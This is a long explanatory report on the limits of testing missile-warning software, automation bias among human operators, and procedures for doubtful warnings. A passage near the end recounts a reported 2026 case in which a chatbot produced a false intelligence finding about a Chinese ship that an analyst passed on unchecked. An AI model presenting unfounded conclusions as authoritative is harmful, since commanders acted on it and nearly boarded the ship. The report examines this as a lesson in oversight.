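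Testing can continue after DOT&E stops overseeing a program. DOT&E ended its oversight of a new military weather satellite in July 2025, and the Space Force still carried out a planned simulated cyberattack on it in August. But a Space Force unit, rather than DOT&E, approved the test plan. The tests may have been just as good, though the organisation that wanted the satellite was now also setting the standard for testing it.

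Two Democrats in Congress objected that some of the dropped projects could become part of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Breaking Defense. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the office will have the resources it needs. DOT&E does not yet know the effect of recent cuts across the Pentagon's test workforce and plans to study which expertise is now missing. It observed only five of the 22 missile-defence tests and demonstrations it listed for the year to September 2025. That year includes months before and after the cuts, so the figure cannot show that the cuts were the reason DOT&E observed so few.

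Meanwhile, the Pentagon is changing how it buys software. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Ainsworth described a policy of putting basic versions into service quickly and improving them afterwards. Krasnow reports that Major General Stephen Purdy, a senior adviser on space acquisition, praised a "speed mindset" and pointed to a radar project that went from creation to approval in under six months.

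There are good arguments for this approach. Slow projects have not produced reliably tested software either. The GPS control software was more than nine years late when the Space Force accepted it from Raytheon, and the most serious problems emerged only afterward. Keeping SPADOC while waiting for a perfect replacement was also risky because the system was struggling to keep up with the growing number of satellites. DOT&E wants developers and operational testers to work together from the start, because faults are much cheaper to fix early. It also wants software to have built-in diagnostic tools so that problems show up during normal use, as Patriot's timing fault did on the Israelis' data recorders.

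The main objection is that independent testing can fall behind the software. ATLAS's developers work in quarterly increments, so an assessment that takes six months to publish may describe a version that is already two updates old. An update that improves how the software handles familiar objects can also change how it handles unfamiliar ones, and a quick check on familiar data won't detect this. DOT&E raises a similar concern about THAAD, an Army missile-defence system. MDA has been updating THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and DOT&E says those updates should go through operational testing.

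A short trial followed by frequent updates is easier to justify for a satellite catalogue than for missile warning. ATLAS handles new objects every day. If it matches one to the wrong satellite, the next few passes will often expose the error, and analysts usually have time to correct it. Missile-warning software processes far fewer real launches and has never had to process a large attack. Users can't be expected to find its most serious faults in ordinary use, so testers have to look for them beforehand, though no number of successful tests can rule out every failure.

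## Can testing show that software will cope with an object it has never met?

Testers can calculate how often software might still fail after a run of successful tests, and the rate is usually higher than people expect. The calculation assumes that the next object comes from the same mix as the test objects. An object of a new kind falls outside that mix, so even a very long run of successes is weak evidence of how the software will handle it.

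### What a clean record proves

Suppose software fails on a fraction p of launches, and a failure on one launch has no effect on the next. The chance that it handles n launches without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For more than a few launches, it is close to a simple fraction:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
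|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Software that passes all 20 flights in a live missile test programme, which is a large number for such tests, could still fail on as many as 14% of launches, or one in seven. If it fails one of the 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

The same rule applies to false alarms, counting years instead of launches. To show with 95% confidence that a system produces a serious false alarm at most once in ten years, its operators would need about 30 years without one. Running ten command posts for three years each would not be equivalent if they all used the same satellites, because one sunlit cloud could cause a false alarm at all ten.

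No version of the software is likely to run unchanged for 30 years anyway. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Strictly, the count of time without a false alarm starts again after every update. If developers replace the software every three months, a version that never raises a false alarm shows only that false alarms come less often than about once a month. The record of earlier versions is still some evidence when the update is small, but nobody has a good way of calculating how much.

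Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident someone with no prior opinion of a program should be that it will keep working. After 30 years without a failure, the chance of another ten is 75%, and the chance of another 30 is only 50%. To be much more confident, that person needs good reasons beyond the test record.

In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to a system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

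They found an exception. If a system needs to respond only once a month and testers can run ten cases a second, testing would take only 16 days. Missile warning software doesn't qualify because it processes sensor readings all day, even though real launches are rare. Testers also need to know the right answer to every case, and working that out often takes longer than running the case.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would go wrong about every five years, usually because of a different fault each time, and fixing the latest one would hardly change that rate.

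### When the next object is different

All these figures depend on the assumption that the next launch comes from the same population as the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that no method exists for using reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Patriot's short runs in Europe, for example, did not show how the system would perform during a 100-hour run in Saudi Arabia.

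Suppose software has handled 3,000 familiar launches without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate for such launches at 0.1%. The tests set no limit for new types of launch, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1% if 2% of the launches in the next war are of new types, and 50% if half are.

Repeated tests of one type add less evidence than they seem to. If 20 successful flights used four types of target five times each, and the software either always or never copes with a given type, the flights amount to only four trials. The upper limit on the share of types the software fails on is then 53%. Even that figure assumes that the enemy's next missile is drawn at random from the pool that supplied the four targets, and an enemy who knows what the Americans test against has good reason to build something else.

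Software that handles one input may fail on a similar one, because a small change in the input can send it down a different branch of the program. A classifier that handles rockets burning for 60 or 80 seconds could still fail on one that burns for 70. Engineers in other fields can often reason from one case to a nearby one. For example, a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 30-tonne one.

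Knowing how software works gives the best reason to expect it to cope with a new object. A tracker with a ballistic model will follow any warhead that coasts under gravity, and engineers can know this without testing it on every warhead. But this reasoning covers only objects with the property the software relies on. The same tracker will lose a glider, which does not follow a ballistic path. The reasoning is weakest for a trained neural network, because even its developers may not know which features it uses. Shaya's vehicle classifiers, for example, had partly learned to recognise the ground.

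### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The best-known argument about trusting untestable software concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its software would have had to detect an attack, track the missiles, separate warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. On 28 June 1985, David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel advising the project on computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight essays in which he explained his reasons.

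Parnas argued that developers can't write such software without assuming things about the targets. Those assumptions determine how the software recognises an object, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. The enemy's warheads and decoys would be unknown until the battle, and the enemy could change some of them that day. Developers would have no way to test the software realistically beforehand.

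David Parnas wrote that ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war would be over before anyone could make such repairs. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

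That December, the rest of the panel replied in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, that software of this size would contain errors, and that the designs contractors had shown the panel could not be tested adequately. But it blamed those designs, which depended on closely coordinating every sensor and weapon.

The panel estimated that in some cases close coordination improved performance by only about 20%. It preferred small groups of satellites that could fight mostly on their own. Engineers could then test one group and infer how the whole system would perform, much as they did for America's nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test shots hit their targets, planners can assume that about 80% would hit them in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

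This comparison works for mechanical faults and for errors that spread from one computer to the next, but it works badly for unfamiliar targets. The groups of satellites would presumably run the same software, so a decoy that fooled one group would probably fool them all at the same time, even if they never exchanged a message.

The panel's other main proposal was to build several simulators separately, so that their results could be checked against one another, and to feed simulated attacks through the real system after deployment. This would expose many errors of timing, overload and communication, which cause a large part of the failures in big systems. It would do little to answer Parnas's first objection, because the people writing the simulators would have to guess what the enemy's decoys looked like, just as the people writing the defence software did.

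Both sides also appealed to the record of other large systems. The panel noted that errors in the Space Shuttle's software had delayed launches, but none had appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. Officials of the missile-defence project pointed out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without fully testing them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress whose advisers included Parnas and one of the panel's members, answered that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. The office saw a "significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its performance, in its first real war.

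The Office of Technology Assessment had the stronger argument. The Shuttle flew planned routes, and nobody was trying to deceive it. Nobody has used Minuteman in a war, so its deployment shows that governments will accept an untested risk, not that the risk is small. Even the telephone network was less reliable than its record suggested. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

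Parnas's central claim still holds, because nobody can stage a first battle against unknown targets as a test in advance. His doubts about mathematical proof are partly out of date. He noted that the programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and proof tools have improved a lot since. But a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody can write a trustworthy specification for recognising a missile they know nothing about.

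Parnas was judging a system meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, so his conclusion doesn't extend to every missile defence. A defence that stops a few missiles can be worth having. DOT&E credits the current homeland system with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The regional defences have been used repeatedly in combat in the Middle East, with software updates between attacks, and Parnas thought this kind of learning was essential.

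The panel was right that looser coupling keeps errors local and makes the parts easier to test. But its confidence that tests of the parts would predict how the whole system performed in a war is not justified for targets that none of the parts had encountered.

Missile warning software is easier to test than the proposed shield because it runs every day on real data and people check its output. This constantly tests how it handles ordinary rockets, fires and satellites. Parnas's objection still applies in full to a large attack and to missiles nobody has seen.

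### Partial evidence

The closest thing to testing software on a new object is to withhold whole types of object from its developers. An independent tester could, for example, hold back every recording of 20 types of missile until the software is finished. If the software then neither loses nor confidently mislabels any of the 20, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on such failures at 15% of types. That limit applies to future types only if they resemble the ones held back.

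The tester can make that condition more plausible by splitting the types by date. Developers would get data only on missiles first seen before 2015, for example, and the test would use later ones, which reflect choices that real adversaries made. A set of held-out types can provide only one valid test, because those types are no longer unfamiliar once developers have seen the results and adjusted the software.

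Varying a simulated missile's properties, as DOT&E recommends, shows where the software stops working, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties with five settings each give nearly 9.8 million combinations, though a computer can run a great many of them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long test runs practical, but that the doubt was now about whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator has a new missile's physics badly wrong, ten million successful runs do not reduce that chance.

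Engineers can also inject faults by cutting off a sensor, delaying messages or corrupting a missile count. These tests give good evidence that the software detects those particular faults and falls back safely. Changing zeros to 2s in NORAD's outgoing messages would have exposed the weakness behind the June 1980 alarms, if anyone had thought to try it.

The developers of Safeguard, an early American missile-defence system, designed it to tolerate certain faults, then found in prototype tests that they had chosen the wrong ones. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that they fixed this in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10% of the operational code, because the design made such changes easy. Fault injection can therefore improve a system even when the first list of faults is poor, as long as realistic tests follow.

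Replaying old incidents takes little effort, and every warning system should probably have to pass tests based on the sunlit clouds of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Passing shows that the software no longer makes those mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the software will avoid new ones, since the developers knew the answers. Replay is also limited because modern tracking software directs where sensors look next, while a recording contains only what the sensors observed at the time. If the new software would have pointed a radar somewhere else, the recording can't show what the radar would have found.

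Once the software is in service, a monitor can compare incoming measurements with those in the tests to show when the test results no longer apply. Suppose that 1% of ordinary tracks look unlike anything in the test data. If nothing has changed, there is only about a 1 in 300 chance that five or more of the next 100 tracks will look unfamiliar. Engineers should investigate if that happens. The monitor does not show whether the software's labels are wrong. Because one unfamiliar track in 100 is normal, it is also much better at detecting a gradual change than a single new missile.

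Keeping an older system running gives the crew something to compare with, and the older system has a long record. But two programs are less independent than they look. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but shared failures were far more common.

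Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. An unfamiliar object is presumably a hard input, so an older system is most useful as a check if it uses a different sensor or method.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that combining a good development record with a long test without failures raises confidence only modestly. They saw more promise in designing the wider system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear regulators took that approach. Their guidelines did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

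### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative is an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks. In September 2026, its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new kind of inspection, the fail-safe review, in every country with nuclear weapons. The group defines these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. Their purpose is to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

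The group argues that keeping a human in control of launch decisions is not enough, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. A commander could keep full authority over a launch while depending on software for nearly all information about the attack. The group also warns that earlier reviews assumed people could adequately test a technology, which may no longer be true.

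A review would have to begin by finding out where the system uses AI. This is hard when commercial firms build the models and, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative says, few of their staff understand nuclear operations. Reviewers could then trace a warning from the sensor to the president and note each point where software selects, labels or summarises information. They could check whether a second source of evidence bypasses that software, and whether anyone tests the system again after a model changes.

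They could also insist on precise claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit. For Patriot in 1991, an honest claim would have given the number of hours the battery could run before a restart, which the crew at Dhahran needed to know.

No review could settle whether the software will recognise a missile that nobody has seen. Even independent reviewers would have the same recordings and simulations as the testers, and no data from future missiles. Periodic reviews, like slow test reports, also go out of date when developers keep updating a model.

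Reviewers can make the next failure less dangerous without predicting it. Before June 1980, a reviewer who knew nothing about the faulty chip could have questioned SAC's order to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack.

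## How do people behave when automated warnings are wrong or unsure?

After the false alarms of June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Experiments suggest that people often skip a check like this, even when they know the software makes mistakes and better evidence is on the same screen. They also sometimes reject software that is right, and they can misunderstand what it means when software gives no answer.

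### Following a wrong prompt

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it against other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software gave no prompt.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that signalled when to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

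Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events with no prompt | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | no prompts given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83 | 72 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

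The aid improved the overall score, so it would seem successful if judged only by the total. But it made students much worse at the few events where it failed. In missile warning, those events could include the first launch of a new missile.

The students thought the aid was only about 81% reliable, though it gave notice of 94% of events. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six wrong prompts, so overrating the aid doesn't explain the errors.

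These were students, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Professional pilots have more at stake and more training, but they made similar errors in a simulator study described by Aviation Today (2000). The cockpit display falsely showed an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

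Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, because they expected it. Investigators should therefore be wary of relying on a crew's memory of what was on the screen.

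Skitka tried several remedies with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person, telling students that they must check every prompt, and adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no significant difference. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt.

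The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague whose only job was checking might have been more useful. Even so, the result suggests that having two people look at the same screen is a weak safeguard. In 1979 and 1980, the other command posts were useful because they had separate data.

### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to air defence. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and asked them to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

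Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits.

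The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the pictures contained enough information to check the advice, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

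Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a gap, but they could not adjust for every difference between West Point cadets and the public. They had also surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI. And the cadets were students answering a short online survey, so officers who have spent months working with one system may behave differently.

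Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The researchers count 516, so they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. They would then be counting cadets who kept a correct first answer as having rejected correct advice.

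### False alarms and misses

A crew that has seen many false alarms might ignore the next real one. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alarms with misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They divide trust into compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means continuing with other work when it doesn't.

In one experiment, 32 students followed a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge moved outside its safe range and the student had to report a failure. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms of different quality.

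| Alarm | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms, in 40 normal trials | Students' sensitivity | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 3.0 | 94% |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.2 | 95% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.0 | 85% |

Sensitivity measures how well students told failures from normal readings. It is the gap, in standard deviations, between the averages of two bell curves. The heat sensor in the first invented example would score 4. The last column converts each score into the share of answers that someone equally willing to make either kind of error would get right.

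Both imperfect alarms were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the one prone to false alarms did more harm. Students who had it did worse than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures learned to watch the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of those failures.

Students who had frequent false alarms still reported a failure after 93% of the real alarms, but also after 35% of the false ones. They followed the joystick target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even when no alarm sounded and nothing was wrong. Apparently they had started checking the gauge all the time, although their alarm never missed a failure. The false alarms had reduced both their reliance and their compliance.

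These findings apply only partly to missile warning. In the group that received false alarms, about 44% of alarms were false, while the Space Force has reported about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile event. A crew working for months at that rate might dismiss alerts much more readily than students did in a single session. The experiment also treated misses and false alarms as equally serious. It therefore offers weak support for letting a warning system miss more missiles, but good support for removing false alarms with better information, such as a second kind of sensor.

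### When the crew was wrong

People can also reject correct information from software. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the identification with their own incorrect judgement. They present this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is reliable.

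Their account is a single sentence citing an earlier report, so it is thin evidence of what the crew's displays showed. But even if Aegis had only shown information from which the crew could have recognised an airliner, they would still have misjudged good data. Telling crews to trust their own judgement over the computer would then have been the wrong remedy. Stanislav Petrov happened to be right to distrust a new warning system in 1983, but distrust alone does not help people tell a false warning from a true one.

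The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong label. Horowitz and Kahn describe that accident and the loss of the American F/A-18 as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. One of their sources is *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report by John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army.

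Skitka's results suggest why a crew in that position would find it hard to supervise the system. When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed far more events than students who had the same gauges but no aid. A Patriot operator who normally follows the automation may have little practice at judging a track without it, and the crew in Kuwait had about a minute to judge one. Aviation Today argued that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to keep up their skills are likely to monitor it better the rest of the time. This is plausible, but the article cites no test of it.

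### Grading the alarms

In all these cases, the software either gave a definite answer or gave none. It could instead show how likely each alert is to be real. In the invented heat-sensor example, with 10,000 harmless sources and 100 launches, an ordinary alarm sounds for any reading above 14. A graded alarm might mark readings from 14 to 16 as "possible" and higher ones as "likely".

| Alert | Launches | False alarms | Share that are real |
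|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm, above 14 | 98 | 228 | 30% |
| "Likely", above 16 | 84 | 13 | 87% |
| "Possible", 14 to 16 | 14 | 215 | 6% |

The crew can now respond at once to the likely alerts and look for other evidence on the possible ones, even though the sensor is no better.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, write that three-stage alarms can reduce the problems people have with ordinary ones. The extra information can guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate. According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), earlier experiments found that people varied their responses more by stage and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. More stages are not necessarily better, because people might cope with the added complexity by treating some stages alike.

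Grading has a drawback for missile warning because real launches are much rarer than in the example. With one launch for every 10,000 harmless sources, about 94% of the "likely" alerts would be false, and a crew might reasonably question what "likely" meant.

The other drawback is that when the software detects an unfamiliar missile, it can mark most of the launches as "possible", the grade that the crew has learned to treat as probably harmless. In the same example, the new missile's cooler exhaust averages 13. Out of 100 launches, the software would mark about 7 as likely and 24 as possible, and would miss the other 69.

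A confidence percentage is a finer version of the same idea, and it depends even more on the number being right. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study responded sensibly to a description of how well someone had tested the source. A crew that responded just as sensibly to a softmax score of 94% would still misjudge the new missile in the earlier example, because the score would be wrong.

### When the software declines to answer

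A classifier that abstains leaves the decision to a person. Two experiments show that people's accuracy then differs from their past accuracy without AI, which designers often use to estimate how well this will work.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online to say whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The animals were often distant or partly hidden. The researchers used only photographs that the AI was unsure about, chosen so that its best guess was right half the time.

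Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI, and 61.9% of the time when a message told them the AI had deferred to them. Based on the averages Bondi and colleagues report, showing the AI's guess without that message lowered accuracy to about 56%, and showing both gave about 59%.

Seeing the AI's guess raised people's accuracy by about 5 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by about 9 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so the guess had fewer mistakes to correct. On the ones it got wrong, they agreed with it less than half the time, so it could mislead them more often.

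Bondi and colleagues think the message helped because people concentrated harder once they realised the photograph was difficult. They did not test this explanation, and they doubt that the same pattern will appear in every task. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when told the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to show much.

Anyone who looked closely enough at these photographs could find the animal, but studying a radar track more closely will not identify a new missile if the radar has not collected the information needed.

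*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied professionals doing a more complicated task. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients described in an online survey. Each patient was short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. For half of the clinicians, it withheld its wrong scores and a few correct ones, and showed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician, but it still showed its scores for the other conditions.

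The table covers the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Wrong score shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained instead of showing a wrong score, clinicians did not give the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had caused, but they were just as likely to withhold a needed one. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. The clinicians always did their cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the change.

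Before their first case with AI, the clinicians whose AI could abstain had to tick a box confirming that an abstention did not indicate whether the AI had predicted the condition. Many still seem to have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with scores may instead have come to mind more easily than the one without.

A missile-warning crew could make the same mistake. If software labels five tracks as missiles and a sixth as unknown, the crew may concentrate on the five and treat the sixth as less dangerous. The crew of the USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake after a night of real attacks, firing on jets that the software had correctly labeled unknown. People probably interpret "unknown" according to what they already expect, which could lead to either mistake.

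Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one at work, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points when the AI abstained, compared with 13 points for the rest. Jabbour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The experienced group was also older and included more doctors, which might explain the difference.

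None of these experiments involved a missile-warning crew, and few of the participants did similar work. The pilots and clinicians are the closest, since both make urgent decisions with incomplete information, and both made errors much like the students' errors. This is good reason to expect the same kinds of error from warning crews, but the percentages may differ because they depend on the task, the training and how often the software is wrong.

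### The Chinese cargo ship

People in the experiments knew that a computer was advising them, but in a real organisation, several people may pass on an output until nothing shows where it came from.

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a flawed intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the US war with Iran. The incident shows how people can come to trust an unchecked answer, although the failure was in intelligence rather than tracking.

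According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst did not notice the error. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

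Commanders received a report that looked like any other and acted on it. Each step had made the conclusion look more official without adding evidence. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had produced its contents and misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The story comes from four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command involved had issued a statement when Hindustan Times published its account. The sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them.

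## What should a supervisor do when the software cannot characterise an object?

The operation against the Chinese ship stopped because officials went back to the evidence behind a report. A supervisor who gets a report of an unknown object has to do much the same, sometimes within minutes and without knowing whether the object is a missile, a balloon or debris. The United States has long-standing procedures for doubtful warnings, but the public ones deal mainly with possible missile attacks rather than unidentified objects.

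### The conference calls of 1980

In 1980, American duty officers handled doubtful warnings through conference calls. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels.

| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Judge whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
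| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Establish the nature of the threat and start protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Deal with a threat that persisted | 0 |

The display conferences averaged about seven a day, so crews had plenty of practice. Higher-level conferences were much rarer and could set off military activity by themselves. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

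### What is public about the procedure now

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) is the fullest recent account. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, issued the instruction in 2011, and the government released a redacted copy in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction mentions National Event and National Threat conferences, which look like successors to the calls of 1980.

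The instruction defines a missile threat by where the missile might land, so a crew does not need to know its type. Any missile event that could threaten North America, Hawaii, American forces or allies counts. The definition is sensible, but none that Hayes quotes covers a real object that may not be a missile.

According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), crews must report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat about four minutes after a Russian launch. None of these answers lets them tell a commander that the sensors have found a real object but nobody knows what it is.

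Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should be separate from those who respond to it. Blair writes that Strategic Command has since become more central to judging whether an attack is under way, while still advising the president on how to respond. NORAD still assesses attacks on North America, so some separation remains, but it seems weaker than the senators wanted.

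### Labels for unidentified objects

Air-defence crews in the United States and NATO give each track one of seven standard identities: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. A track is "pending" if nobody has evaluated it yet, "unknown" if somebody has evaluated it but could not identify it, and "suspect" if its behaviour or origin suggests it may be hostile.

A supervisor should change a track from unknown to suspect only because of new evidence about the object, not because of time pressure or merely because of earlier attacks. The crew of the USS Gettysburg, for example, fired on the Navy's own jets after a night of attacks.

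Space-tracking crews use different labels. U.S. Strategic Command's *Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a partly declassified directive, sorts uncorrelated targets (UCTs) by their apparent size on radar and by whether they might come from a new foreign launch. It warns that radio interference, noise, aircraft, the Moon and the Sun can produce false UCTs. Its rule for doubtful cases is "Unless confirmed as False, treat all UCT indications as authentic". This means crews should assume that the object exists, but not necessarily that it is dangerous.

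### How much a warning should change the odds

A supervisor can estimate the chance of an attack by starting with the odds before the warning and adjusting them for each piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is during an attack than when there is no attack. In this invented example, the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 on an ordinary day and 1 to 100 in a crisis.

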